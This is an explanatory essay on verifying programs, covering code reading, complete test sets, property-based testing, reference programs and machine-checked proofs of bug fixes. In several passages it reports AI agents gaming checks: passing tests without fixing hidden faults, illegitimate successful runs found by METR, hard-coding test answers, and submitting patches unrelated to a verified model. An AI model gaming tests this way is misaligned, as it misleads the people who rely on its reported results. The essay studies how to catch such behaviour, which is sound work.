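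An agent that revises a program until the checks pass has no reason to correct a fault that the checks miss. SpecBench supports this, finding that further rounds of searching for a solution generally did not narrow the gap between scores on visible and held-out tests. But a fix can also correct faults that the checks missed. A programmer who responds to the complaint about 1900 by writing the full century rule for leap years also corrects 2100, which nobody had complained about. The checks can also improve as users report new faults. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues more generally that people can probably fix a problem by trial and error as long as they can see it. *Automated Alignment is Harder than You Think* (Bowkis and colleagues) accepts that in most fields later research or practical use reveals hidden mistakes. It makes an exception for AI alignment, the effort to make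 AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because a mistaken safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous model before anyone noticed the mistake.

One argument for reading the source is that researchers look for a bug when a result disappoints them but accept a result they hoped for. For example, a team comparing ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision might have a bug in its scoring code that inflates the results of some methods. The tests would still pass if they checked only that data moves correctly from one stage to the next, and the team could adopt a poor method over a better one without ever looking for the bug. This is plausible, but the argument doesn't include a measurement of how often it happens. There is better evidence that successes can hide failures. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed successful runs on its Time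 Horizon 1.1 tasks and found that at least 16% of those on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. The remedy is to check good results as carefully as bad ones, for example by reading the source or repeating the experiment with independently written code.

The argument is therefore a good case for reading code whose faults would be serious and slow to appear. It gives little reason to read every line of code for an ordinary web page, where users soon complain and a fix takes minutes. On this argument, understanding the code is also necessary but not sufficient. A researcher can understand all of a training program and still have to run experiments to find out how the resulting model behaves.

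### Tired readers, misleading names and unread libraries

Readers get tired, and agents write a great deal of code. Dijkstra illustrated how much size matters with the telephone directory, where finding the owner of a given number is easy for a village but a major task for a city. He also noted that small doubts about the parts of a program compound. If each part has a 99.9% chance of being correct, a program with 1,000 such parts has only about a 37% chance of being correct throughout. Stepwise abstraction helps because the work of reading then grows with the length of the text instead of the number of routes through it, but a long program still takes a long time to read. Turing proposed that the writer do more of the work, and a team can likewise require an agent to supply the assertions and invariants. The reader must still check them against the code, since an agent that misunderstood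 the task may repeat its mistake in the explanation.

Readers also take shortcuts. They see a function called `is_leap_year`, or the comment "handles century years", and assume the code does what the words suggest. Linger and colleagues train readers to work out what the code does from its operations and then judge whether the comment is right. How well reviewers do this in practice is an empirical question.

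Hardly anyone reads everything a program depends on. A reader of program A trusts Python to calculate remainders correctly, and a larger program may use dozens of libraries that its reviewers have never opened. Hoare says that a proof about a program applies only if the language and the machine behave as the proof assumes. When a number grows too large, for example, one machine may stop, another may keep the largest value it can hold, and a third may start again from zero. In *Assertions*, a later memoir, Hoare recalls designing a compiler that checked every access to an array, a numbered list of values, to keep programs from behaving unpredictably. Programmers could then work out what a program would do from its source without knowing about the compiler or the machine. For libraries, a reader can rely on each library's specification, but only if it is accurate. Testing has an advantage here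 because a test runs the real library along with the program.

A reading of the source is an informal proof, which can be wrong. Even a careful proof can be so long that few people will check it. Dijkstra admitted that the length of his proof about a simple loop infuriated him, and he did not expect programmers to write one for every loop. Linger and colleagues reply that people make fewer mistakes when they reason mathematically, and can catch more of the mistakes they do make by checking one another's work. Having a computer check a fully formal proof removes mistakes in the reasoning but not in the specification.

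## When a finite set of tests settles correctness

According to the third view, running a program and reading it can lead to the same verdict if the testers know enough about how the program works. Dijkstra's remark that testing never shows the absence of bugs does not rule this out, because it was about testers who run a mechanism without looking inside it.

Testers who want certainty need a *complete test set*. A test set is complete for a class of programs if every program in the class that passes all the tests is correct. Suppose a customer knows that a leap-year function is one of the four programs A, B, C and D. Tests for 1900 and 2008 are complete for this class, because B and C each fail at least one of them, and A and D are correct.

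The same method works for any finite list of candidates, provided the tester knows that the program is on the list. For each wrong candidate, the tester picks one input that the candidate gets wrong. Johannes Martin (1976), in *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification*, proved that the expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a long list may need only a few tests. In the worst case, each wrong candidate fails on a single input that all the others get right, and the tester needs a separate test for each one.

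### Goodenough and Gerhart's answer to Dijkstra

In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), Goodenough and Gerhart answered Dijkstra with a theorem about rules for choosing tests. Many different test sets can satisfy the same rule, such as "test one year from each of the calendar's four groups". A rule is *reliable* for a program if the program passes either all of the test sets that satisfy the rule or none of them. It is *valid* if at least one of those sets exposes an error whenever the program is wrong. The University of Washington's *Consistent and complete* teaches the same two conditions under the names in its title.

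The theorem follows in two steps. If the program is wrong, it fails some test set that satisfies the rule, because the rule is valid. It then fails all the other such sets too, because the rule is reliable. A program that passes even one of these sets is therefore correct.

The rule about the four groups is valid for every program, because a wrong program fails on at least one year and a tester could pick that year. It is reliable for program B, which fails on every year in the same group as 1900. But it is not reliable for program C, which passes with 1999, 2004, 1900 and 2000 but fails if 2008 replaces 2004.

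Many teams instead measure how much of the code their tests run. Program B has one line and no branches, so a single test for 1996 runs all of it. Goodenough and Gerhart showed by example why covering every statement or every path is usually not enough. Martin (1976) reached the same conclusion in *Program Testing and Conditional Correctness* and added that testing every path is highly redundant.

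### Running every possible input

If a program is deterministic and keeps no state, it always returns the same output for the same input, so testing every possible input settles whether its outputs are right. This kind of complete test set requires very little knowledge of the program. The time needed to run it depends on the size of the input. The times in this table assume a billion tests per second.

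| Input | Possible values | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One 32-bit number | 4,294,967,296 | 4.3 seconds |
| One 64-bit number | about 1.8 × 10^19 | about 585 years |
| Two 64-bit numbers | about 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^22 years |

It is practical to test every value of a 32-bit input. Tsai (2014), in *There's Only Four Billion Floats—So Test Them All!*, quotes the programmer Bruce Dawson on a blog post that offered fast rounding functions and said they were correct. The function for rounding up gave wrong answers for many of the numbers it was supposed to handle, including the number one.

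Mathematics can sometimes make a 64-bit search feasible too. In *Computing hard-to-round cases of sin, cos, tan in double precision*, Lefèvre, Ly and Zimmermann looked for the inputs whose sine is hardest to round correctly because its true value lies extremely close to the point where rounding changes direction. A straightforward check takes about 10,000 processor cycles per input, which is far too slow. But inputs spaced by almost exactly a multiple of 2π have nearly the same sine, so one cubic formula can cover a run of about 87,000 of them, and each input then needs only three additions and a comparison. This let the search cover the 4.5 quadrillion numbers between one power of two and the next in a few hours. It still visited every input, but it relied on facts about the sine function that no tester could have learned from outputs alone.

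### Polynomials and random points

Knowing more about a program can reduce the number of tests much further. Suppose the program and the specification are both polynomials in one variable, meaning they use only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Let d be the highest power in either. Their difference is then a polynomial of degree at most d, which equals zero at no more than d points unless it is zero everywhere. So if the program and the specification agree on d + 1 different inputs, they agree on every input.

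McBride, in *A polynomial testing principle*, extends this to sums, so that a few tests can replace a proof by induction. For example, a well-known formula states that

1³ + 2³ + … + n³ = (n(n + 1)/2)².

Both sides are polynomials of degree 4 in n, so five checks are enough. Both sides equal 0, 1, 9, 36 and 100 for n = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the formula is right for every n. Five tests would not be enough without the limit on the degree. A program that computes the right-hand side and then adds n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) passes all five, but is too high by 120 at n = 5.

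With several variables, a tester who can only evaluate the polynomial may need as many as (d + 1)^v points, where v is the number of variables. For ten variables and degree 5, that is about 60 million. In 1978 DeMillo and Lipton published a much quicker method, which they had developed for testing programs. The tester chooses the value of each variable at random from a set S. *The Curious History of the Schwartz-Zippel Lemma* (Lipton, 2009) gives their bound: a wrong program gives the right answer at such a point with probability at most dv/|S|, where |S| is the size of S. If S contains 1,000 values, the bound is 5% in the example. A wrong program then has at most about a one in 3.2 million chance of passing five independent tests, and a correct program always passes.

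A sharper bound, which Lipton credits to Jack Schwartz, is d/|S|, or 0.5% in the example. It follows from writing the difference between program and specification as a polynomial in one variable, x, whose coefficients are polynomials in the other variables. If k is the highest power of x, the coefficient of x^k has degree at most d − k. If the bound holds for one fewer variable, random values make this coefficient zero with probability at most (d − k)/|S|. If the coefficient is not zero, the difference is a polynomial of degree k in x, which is zero for at most k of the |S| possible values of x, so with probability at most k/|S|. The two probabilities add up to at most d/|S|.

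These bounds apply only if the program is a polynomial of limited degree and its writer could not predict the test points. A writer who knows the five points can pass the tests by hard-coding the five answers.

### Sorting with zeros and ones

A sorting network is a fixed list of pairs of positions. At each pair, the network compares the two values there and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Ten different numbers can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, but the 1,024 sequences of zeros and ones are enough to test a ten-input network.

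To see why, suppose a network leaves a larger value x in front of a smaller value y. Replace every input that is at least x with 1 and every other input with 0. This can make two values equal but never reverses their order, so each comparison still puts the smaller value first. The new output is the old output with the same replacements, so it has a 1 in front of a 0. Any network that fails on some list of numbers therefore also fails on a list of zeros and ones.

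For example, a faulty network for three inputs compares positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, and stops. It turns 3, 2, 1 into 2, 1, 3, leaving 2 in front of 1. Replacing the 3 and the 2 with 1s, and the original 1 with a 0, gives the test 1, 1, 0. The network turns this into 1, 0, 1, which is also out of order.

The 1,024 tests are complete for networks but not for sorting programs in general. This function passes all of them:

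```python
def sort_ten(t):
    return [0] * t.count(0) + [1] * t.count(1)
```

The program counts the zeros and ones and writes them out in order, but it returns an empty list when given ten other numbers. A reader can see at once that it is not a sorting network, which is enough reason to reject the test results.

### Machines with a bounded number of states

In many programs, the response to an input depends on earlier inputs, so a test has to be a sequence of inputs. Sequences can be any length, but a finite set of them can still be complete if the program has a limited number of *states*, meaning situations that may differ in how the program responds to later inputs.

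Consider a turnstile with two inputs, a coin and a push. When it is locked, a push gets the response "blocked". A coin gets "thanks" and unlocks it. When it is unlocked, another coin gets "thanks" and changes nothing, while a push gets "opens" and locks it again. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, gives a way to build complete tests for such machines. The tester first finds sequences that reach every state and try every input there. The tester then adds inputs that reveal which state the machine has reached. For the turnstile, one more push is enough, because only a locked turnstile blocks it. Leaving out sequences that merely repeat the beginning of a longer one, three tests remain, each starting from a locked turnstile:

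| Inputs | Expected responses |
|---|---|
| push, push | blocked, blocked |
| coin, coin, push | thanks, thanks, opens |
| coin, push, push | thanks, opens, blocked |

By Chow's theorem, any program with at most two states that passes these three tests behaves correctly on every sequence of coins and pushes, however long. A program with three states can pass and still be wrong. For example, it might lock again after the third coin in a row, which none of the tests would detect. Allowing for a third state adds longer sequences to the suite, including three coins followed by a push, which exposes the fault. Each further state the tester allows for makes the longest sequences one input longer and multiplies their number by the number of possible inputs. With four possible inputs, allowing for ten extra states multiplies the number of longest sequences by about a million.

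Chow tried the method with pencil and paper. A module of a process control system, with five states and four inputs, needed 48 sequences. They revealed an error that a tester could miss even after trying every transition between states. A graphics command language with seven states and 18 inputs needed about 400 sequences, which revealed eight errors. In both cases, Chow assumed that the correct version had no more states than the design under test.

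That assumption is hard to justify from outside the program. Every computer has finite memory and so finitely many states, but Peleska (2008) points out that there are far too many for any practical test. Peleska's example of hidden state is a counter that overflows after many ordinary inputs. Chow found that few real programs are purely finite-state machines, because most also manipulate data. In one software project, such machines governed the order of operations in ten modules, which made up a quarter of the code.

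In *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines*, Huang and Peleska (2021) later loosened what such a suite checks by letting each requirement name a set of acceptable outputs. One of their two methods produces suites that guarantee the stated requirements without forcing every program to respond in the same way, which reduces the risk of rejecting correct programs.

### Gaudel's hypotheses

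In each of these cases, a finite test set is complete only because the testers assume something about the program. Marie-Claude Gaudel, in *Testing can be formal, too*, published in 1995, made this the basis of a general theory. Gaudel starts with an *exhaustive test set*, which applies every rule in a formal specification to every possible value. This set is usually infinite, so the tester adds hypotheses about the program until a finite part of it is enough. Two kinds are especially common:

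- A *uniformity hypothesis* divides the inputs into groups and assumes that if the program is right for one member of a group, it is right for all of them. Under this hypothesis, one year from each of the calendar's four groups is enough.
- A *regularity hypothesis* assumes that if the program is right for all inputs up to a certain size, it is right for larger ones too. A tester who tries a sorting program on every ordering of up to five items, and then trusts it with a thousand, relies on this hypothesis.

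Gaudel insists that anyone who presents a test set should state its hypotheses. The stronger the hypotheses, the fewer tests the tester needs. A tester who assumes almost nothing runs the exhaustive set, while one who assumes that the program is correct runs no tests. Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991) add that a practical set also needs a way to decide whether each result is acceptable. No incorrect program may pass the set if the hypotheses are true, and a correct program must always pass. A test from the exhaustive set never rejects a correct program, because it checks only what the specification requires, but the pylint test that required a function named `get_annotation` can reject one.

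The theory proved useful on real systems. For the door controls of an automatic subway, Gaudel's colleagues turned 25 formal rules into 254 tests. Of these, 230 concerned the emergency stop, and some combined conditions that the certification process had not yet considered. For the overspeed control, the same strategy would have produced 25,920 tests, because one rule takes the lowest of four speed limits and the strategy tried every ordering. The order of the three higher limits makes no difference, so the team changed its hypotheses to avoid most of those tests.

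Another experiment suggests how far such hypotheses can be trusted. Researchers planted deliberate faults in a small procedure from a nuclear safety shutdown system, producing 1,345 altered versions. Five sets of 282 tests, all built on the same hypotheses, each rejected between 96.5% and 97.8% of the altered versions. The sets did better than testing every path through the code, but each still missed roughly 30 to 50 versions.

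### Four hundred leap years

A reader and a tester can divide the work of checking the leap-year function. The Gregorian calendar repeats its pattern of leap years every 400 years. If the reader confirms that the program's answer depends only on the remainder after dividing the year by 400, the tester can use any 400 consecutive years, such as 2001 to 2400, as a complete test set. Every other year leaves the same remainder as one of the tested years, so neither the correct answer nor the program's answer differs between the two.

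Testers cannot establish that condition without running every input, but a reader often can in a few seconds. Program D returns `year % 16 == 0 if year % 25 == 0 else year % 4 == 0`. It uses the year only through its remainders on division by 25, 16 and 4. All three numbers divide 400, so the remainder on division by 400 determines the answer. A reviewer who would have rejected program D for looking strange can therefore accept it with certainty once it passes the 400 tests, without working out why 16 is there or whether the logic is right.

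Testing every year from 2001 to 2400 settles whether a leap-year program is correct if the program uses only the year's remainder after division by 400. Special-casing breaks that assumption. A program that looks the year up in a list of the 97 leap years in that range passes all 400 tests but is wrong for 2404. Testing more years would only require a longer list, but a reader can see immediately that the program compares the year itself rather than a remainder.

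The number of tests that the leap-year function needs depends on what the reader has established about it:

| What is known about the program | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| It keeps no state and accepts any 32-bit year | 4,294,967,296 |
| Its answer depends only on the year's remainder after division by 400 | 400 |
| Its answer is the same for all years within each of the four groups | 4 |
| It is correct | 0 |

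The division of labour is worthwhile only if the assumption is easier to check than the program's correctness. It hardly matters for program A, because a reader can prove the whole program right in four short steps. For some programs, the assumption is the harder of the two to check. In *A leap year check in three instructions*, Hüffner (2025) describes a function that decides whether y is a leap year with the expression `((y * 1073750999) & 3221352463) <= 126976`. The expression multiplies the year by a constant in 32-bit arithmetic, keeps some of the product's binary digits and compares the result with a limit. Hüffner guessed the general form and found the three constants with a solver, a program that searches for values meeting stated conditions.

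The solver first searched for constants that were correct for the years 0 to 400. Hüffner then extended the range, and the final constants are correct from 0 to 102499, more than 256 full calendar cycles. But the function wrongly treats 102500 as a leap year. A tester who assumed that its output repeats every 400 years would therefore have accepted a function that eventually fails, and a casual reader of the expression would have seen nothing wrong.

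*A bit-twiddling marvel* (Cook, 2025) uses a loop to check the function year by year, and refers readers to Hüffner for an explanation of why it works. Hüffner's explanation combines testing and reasoning. The expression contains three divisibility checks. Hüffner justifies two of them by reasoning about binary digits, and establishes the third by running through the years before explaining it too.

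A narrower specification can also remove the problem. Python's dates stop at the year 9999, so a leap-year function for them needs fewer than 10,000 tests, whether or not the answers repeat. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* makes the same point about date functions in general, noting that a team can promise that a function works within a certain range of years and test that whole range.

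Sometimes the customer can guarantee an assumption instead of checking it. A customer who wants a sorting network can ask for a list of positions to compare instead of a program, and run the comparisons with trusted code. Any list the writer submits then has the form of a sorting network, so the 1,024 tests settle whether it is correct without anyone reading it. Few tasks allow such a restricted format, so for most programs a person or tool has to examine the source.

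Gaudel (2017) writes that there is no sensible way to test a system that might be "demonic", but that testers can verify some assumptions by other means, including checks on the program's text. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, similarly looked for finite test sets that suffice as long as the program is not "pathological" and its writer is competent. Those assumptions are reasonable for a programmer trying to write a correct program, but much less safe for a model whose training rewards it for passing the tests.

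### What correct outputs leave open

Even a test of every possible input compares only outputs, so a very slow program can pass. A leap-year function could count up in fours until it reaches or passes the year, which takes about a billion steps for the largest 32-bit years. Program A produces the same answer almost at once. Gaudel's theory does not cover performance. It also does not determine whether an unfinished test has passed or failed, because the specification does not state how long to wait.

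The assumption that a program keeps no state needs checking too. A function that keeps a hidden count of its calls could pass an exhaustive test by answering correctly 4,294,967,296 times, then return false on every later call. A function could also delete a file each time it runs. One precaution Gaudel discusses is to forbid side effects and global variables, whose values survive from one call to the next. Gaudel considers this too strict for realistic programs, but a reader can easily confirm that a function as short as program A has neither.

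Security can depend on how a program reaches the right answer. A simple password check compares the characters one by one and stops at the first mismatch. Its answers are always correct, but it takes slightly longer when the first few characters are right. An attacker who measures the time can therefore guess the password one character at a time.

Finally, the expected results may be wrong. A Mozilla bug report describes a test that checked how Firefox rounds the largest number below 0.5 that the computer can store. The right answer is 0, but the test required 1. Firefox's code contained the same error. It added 0.5 and rounded down, but the sum was so close to 1 that the computer stored it as exactly 1. Testing more inputs does not help if the expected results repeat the program's mistake.

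People may disagree about what the right answer is. In *Floating Point Quality*, Bach (2025) recalls teasing Apple's numerics testers that their job was easy because it involved no user interface, no state and perfectly predictable outcomes. Their lead replied with a rant about how complicated and ambiguous the work was. Chow noted that working out the expected response to each test can reveal gaps and ambiguities in a specification, although no test suite will reveal all of them.

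## Property-based tests, reference programs and machine-checked proofs

A *property-based test* states a rule that every correct output must obey and checks it on many inputs chosen by a computer. This takes less work than working out every expected result by hand, which limits a tester to a few inputs. *Teralizer* (2025), a paper on turning ordinary tests into property-based ones, uses the absolute-value function as an example. A unit test might check that abs(0) is 0, while a property-based test checks that abs(x) = x for many values of x that are at least 0.

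### From a rule to a counterexample

Claessen and Hughes (2000), in *QuickCheck*, pioneered this kind of testing with a tool of about 300 lines for the programming language Haskell. The tester writes the rule and chooses a *generator*, a piece of code that draws random inputs. Most later tools, including Hypothesis for Python, follow much the same procedure, which *Programmable Property-Based Testing* (2026) sets out:

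1. Draw an input from the generator.
2. Run the program on it and check the rule.
3. If the rule holds, draw another input. QuickCheck and Hypothesis both stop after 100 inputs unless the tester chooses another number.
4. If the rule fails, try simpler versions of the input and keep any that still fail, until no simpler one does. This step is known as *shrinking*.

An early user, Andy Gill, added shrinking to QuickCheck because some failing inputs were too large to understand. For example, the faulty version of `extremes` gives 1,000,000 as the smallest number in the list 3, 5, 8. The tool can shrink this list by dropping the 8 and the 5 and lowering the 3 to 1, and the function still gives 1,000,000. The function gives the right answer for 0 alone, so the tool reports the one-item list 1, which a programmer can trace in a few seconds.

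### Weak and strong rules for leap years

A property-based test is only as good as its rule. The rule "every leap year is divisible by 4" is true, but all three of the original leap-year programs obey it, and so does a function that returns false for every year. A stronger rule is that any 400 consecutive years contain 97 leap years. In Hypothesis it looks like this:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

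@given(st.integers(1, 9600))
def test_count(start):
    years = range(start, start + 400)
    assert sum(is_leap(y) for y in years) == 97
```

Program B returns true for 100 of any 400 consecutive years, and program C returns true for at most 3, so both fail for any starting year the generator picks.

| Rule | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every leap year is divisible by 4 | obeys | obeys | obeys |
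| Adding 400 to the year never changes the answer | obeys | obeys | breaks it: 1996 gives true, 2396 false |
| Any 400 consecutive years contain 97 leap years | obeys | breaks it: 100 | breaks it: at most 3 |
| The answer always matches the full calendar rule | obeys | breaks it: 1900 | breaks it: 2008 |

Even the first three rules together do not pin down the right program:

```python
def program_e(year):
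    return year % 4 == 0 and year % 400 < 388
```

Program E satisfies all three, but it wrongly classifies 1900 as a leap year and 1996 as an ordinary one. The old unit test for 1996 would catch the second error.

A few rules can sometimes define a function completely. Claessen and Hughes give two for a function that reverses a list: a one-item list stays as it is, and reversing two joined lists gives the second one reversed, followed by the first one reversed. Only one function satisfies both. A third rule, that reversing a list twice restores it, is not enough on its own, because a function that returns every list unchanged also satisfies it.

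### How many random tests it takes

Suppose the tester uses the full calendar rule and draws years at random. If a program is wrong on a fraction p of the inputs the generator draws, one test misses the fault with probability 1 − p. The probability that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of finding it is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Program B is wrong on 3 years in 400, so p is 0.0075. Program C is wrong on 94 of any 400 consecutive years that include its list, because it recognises only 3 of the 97 leap years among them.

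| Program and generator | p | Tests | Chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program C, 400 years around its list | 0.235 | 20 | 99.5% |
| Program B, any year | 0.0075 | 100 | 53% |
| Program B, any year | 0.0075 | 398 | 95% |
| Program B, half the draws from century years | 0.379 | 10 | 99% |

With the default of 100 tests, program B therefore passes almost half the time. The counting rule detects the fault more reliably with about the same number of calls to the program. One draw makes 400 calls and always exposes B, while 398 random comparisons with the calendar miss the fault one time in twenty.

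The fourth row shows how much depends on the generator. A tester who suspects that the program mishandles century years can find the fault with ten tests, but could also have written a unit test for 1900. A carelessly written generator can make a large number of tests almost worthless. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts an item into an ordered list by drawing random lists and discarding any that were out of order. Short lists are much more likely to be in order by chance, and in one run of 100 tests only 19 of the lists had more than one item. In another program, more than 95% of the tests covered a trivial case. They warn of a "false sense of security" and advise testers to check what the generator draws. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (Ng, Mittelman and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to prove facts about a generator, including how often it draws each kind of input.

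Random testing is very unlikely to find a fault that depends on one particular value out of a very large range. Suppose a payment function charges nothing for one 64-bit account number that its writer chose. A year of random testing at a billion tests a second would have about a 0.17% chance of finding this. Someone reading the source would see the number in one line. A testing tool can also search the source for such constants and try them as inputs, but that method relies on reading the code too.

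### Rules written by models

Property-based testing never became as common as unit testing, partly because programmers find general rules hard to think of. Models can now suggest them. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (2025), Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet write both kinds of test for 16 faulty standard solutions supplied with HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Each kind of test exposed 11 of the 16 faults, and together they exposed 13. Property-based tests were better at finding programs that were too slow, and unit tests were better at finding special cases. Sixteen programs are too few to rank the methods, but the result is consistent with the example of program E, whose fault three general rules miss and one example catches.

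Tanaka and colleagues also cite Property-Generated Solver, a 2025 system that checks a model's code against properties. It solved 23.1% to 37.3% more problems at the first attempt, in relative terms, than methods based on ordinary tests.

In the largest recent study, *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) had an agent write tests for ten established programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compilers GCC and Clang. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which repeated bugs that others had reported independently. Of the other 136, the programs' maintainers confirmed 65, rejected 3 and had not yet settled 68. Most of the bugs were wrong results, which tools that look only for crashes cannot detect. The documentation already stated the rule behind 78% of the tests, so the agent was mostly turning documented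 rules into checks. The study shows that models can write rules that find real faults in heavily tested code, but it does not give a fault rate for AI-generated programs.

Models also write rules that a program was never meant to follow. The agent in *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) reported 984 likely bugs in Python packages. The researchers reviewed 50 of those that a model had ranked as most convincing and judged 28 to be real. People make the same mistake. When Claessen and Hughes tested their own program for matching logical expressions, they found errors in their rules but none in the program, and getting the rules right was perhaps more work than writing the program.

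### Comparing a program with a trusted one

The last row of the table requires the answer to match the full calendar rule, which amounts to a second leap-year program. Testers often check a program against a second one, called a *reference program*, by running both on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. The reference can be an older version, or a slow and simple program that is easy to trust. For example, Hüffner's three-instruction function is very hard to read, but a tester can compare its outputs with those of program A, which a reader has already proved correct.

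Claessen and Hughes compared two methods of finding contradictions in logical formulas and found three bugs, all caused by unstated assumptions about the input. In the study by Naziri and colleagues, 41% of the tests compared an output with one from another run or implementation instead of checking a stated condition.

Reference programs suit AI-generated code well because they supply any number of expected results. *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026) describes several uses. LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, pairs a reference solution with an input generator so graders can produce new tests for each problem. Another system tests a model's version of a function against the original, inside the project the function came from. Syzygy translated Google's compression library Zopfli, about 3,000 lines of code, from C to Rust.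 The translation matched the original on 1,000,000 inputs. If those inputs were independent random draws, a translation that was wrong on more than three inputs in a million would have had less than a 5% chance of matching on all of them.

Comparing a program with a reference program also carries over the reference's mistakes. Lotus 1-2-3 wrongly treated 1900 as a leap year, so a tester who used it as the reference for Excel would have required Excel to include 29 February 1900. If one model writes both programs, both may contain the same misreading of the task. An older version of a program can't show whether a bug fix is correct, because it is wrong on the inputs the fix should change, and it has nothing to compare with a new feature.

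### Checking each answer as it is produced

These tests all run before anyone relies on the program, but a team can also check every answer while the program is in use. Claessen and Hughes credit this idea to Blum and Kannan, who observed that checking an answer often takes much less work than finding it. Blum and Kannan's checker is a second program that does strictly less work than the program it checks and classifies each output as correct or faulty, with a high probability of being right.

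Hoare's postcondition for division can serve as such a checker. Suppose an untrusted writer supplies `divide`:

```python
def checked_divide(x, y):
    q, r = divide(x, y)
    if x != r + y * q or not 0 <= r < y:
        raise ValueError("wrong answer")
    return q, r
```

For whole numbers with y greater than 0, only one pair of whole numbers q and r satisfies the condition, so the check catches every wrong answer. Nobody has to read `divide` or estimate how often it fails. If `divide` contains a branch that returns a wrong answer for one secret 64-bit value, the check stops that answer when somebody enters the value. The user then gets an error message, which is usually much better than a wrong number in an account.

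The reviewer still has to read the checker, and a checker can be too weak. Naziri and colleagues give the example of a sorting program that loses some items. Its output is in order, so a checker that tests only the order accepts it. The checker must also confirm that the output contains the same items as the input.

For some tasks, checking an answer is no easier than computing it. The simplest way to check a leap-year answer is to apply the leap-year rule, so the team might as well use the checker as the program. A checker also misses side effects, such as a deleted file, and cannot handle a function that never returns. The untrusted code should therefore run in isolation, where it cannot damage anything or alter the checker.

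### Machine-checked proofs of bug fixes

A property-based test checks a rule on a sample of the permitted inputs, while a proof establishes that the rule holds for all of them. In a machine-checked proof, the specification is written in a formal language, and a program called a *verifier* checks every step of the reasoning. Because the verifier rejects invalid proofs, a team can accept proofs from a model it doesn't trust.

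Most earlier work of this kind used small exercises that came with a formal specification. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which come from real bug reports in ordinary English. One report was about Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, cutting off the tops of some histograms. The formal specification requires the bounding rectangle to contain every point and each of its four sides to touch a point. Without the second requirement, an enormous rectangle would satisfy the specification.

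A team of AI agents with access to the original fixes wrote these specifications. To keep the proofs manageable, they modelled only the functions that a fix changes, and described the unchanged functions that these call with *axioms*, assumptions that they tested on the real code. The original fix had to satisfy each specification, and the original buggy code had to violate it. Other agents then tried to write wrong programs that would still satisfy the specifications.

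The experiments used Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger models. Ma and colleagues used three verifiers: Nagini, which checks annotated Python; Velvet, a small language inside the proof assistant Lean; and Lean itself. Where results differed by verifier, the table lists them in that order.

| What the agent received | What it had to pass | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
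| The bug report | Hidden tests | 85.0 |
| The bug report | Hidden tests and a search for counterexamples | 58.2 |
| The bug report and a verifier; it wrote its own specification | Hidden tests | 85.6 / 85.0 / 83.8 |
| The same | Hidden tests, verifier and judges | 84.0 / 85.4 / 84.6 |
| The bug report and the places to edit | Hidden tests | 88.2 |
| The same and a verifier; it wrote its own specification | Hidden tests, verifier and judges | 92.0 / 91.8 / 89.6 |
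| The bug report, a correct specification and a verifier | Hidden tests | 96.2 / 94.0 / 95.2 |
| The same | Hidden tests, verifier and judges | 95.0 / 94.0 / 93.6 |
| The bug report and a verifier; it wrote only a specification | An audit of the specification | 46.0 / 60.0 / 61.4 |

The verifier checks a model of the fix that the agent writes in the verifier's own language, not the patch that goes into the project. An agent could therefore prove a trivial implementation correct and submit an unrelated patch that happens to pass the tests. To prevent this, three AI judges read the specification, the verified implementation and the patch, and a majority must agree that the implementation and the patch behave the same way. The connection between the proof and the running code therefore depends on code review by AI. An automatic screen also rejects unfinished proofs and specifications that require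 nothing.

#### Faults in patches that had passed

For the second row of the table, another AI agent looked for faults in the 425 patches that had passed every hidden test. It wrote new tests, and a test counted only if the patch failed it and the original fix passed. The search rejected 134 of the patches (31.5%). Ma and colleagues report 26.8% because they divide by all 500 tasks. They write in one appendix that they had not run this search, although two of their tables include its results. But a similar search rejected 29% of the passing patches from agents that had first written their requirements in structured English.

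Some of these patches may differ from the original fix only in behavior that the bug report doesn't specify. On 242 larger tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the search reduced the pass rate from 61.2% to 17.4%, which would make about 72% of the passing patches faulty. The original fixes for these tasks are about ten times as long, so a reasonable patch has more chances to differ from them. Both figures are strong evidence that the hidden tests are incomplete, but they are less reliable as counts of wrong programs.

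#### Proving the wrong thing

Agents that wrote their own specifications did no better than agents without a verifier. In one run with Nagini, 69 of the 500 submitted patches had a valid proof but failed the hidden tests.

One of them was for the Django date field that crashed when someone entered an enormous year. The agent extended an existing error handler to cover this case and confirmed that the crash was gone. Its specification allowed either a valid date or some fallback text, and the verifier accepted the proof on the first attempt. But the hidden tests required the text "0-0-0", and the patch returned "1234567821345678-1-1". The specification didn't define the fallback text, so no proof based on it could have exposed the difference. Aggarwal and Hu's models had flagged this task as overspecified, so the fault may lie with the agent's specification or with the bug report, and the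 proof doesn't show which.

This kind of omission was the main weakness when agents wrote only a specification. The audit found that 42.5% of the specifications, averaged over the three verifiers, left out part of the behaviour the task required. No other defect affected more than about 13%. Specifications that accompanied failed patches did worse in the audit, but about half of those that accompanied successful patches also failed it.

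A correct specification raised the pass rate by about ten percentage points. Part of the gain came from showing the agent where to make the change, but the specification raised the rate about seven points more than that information alone did. It did not help on the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, where agents with a correct formal specification passed 55.8% to 59.9% of the time, compared with 61.2% for agents without one.

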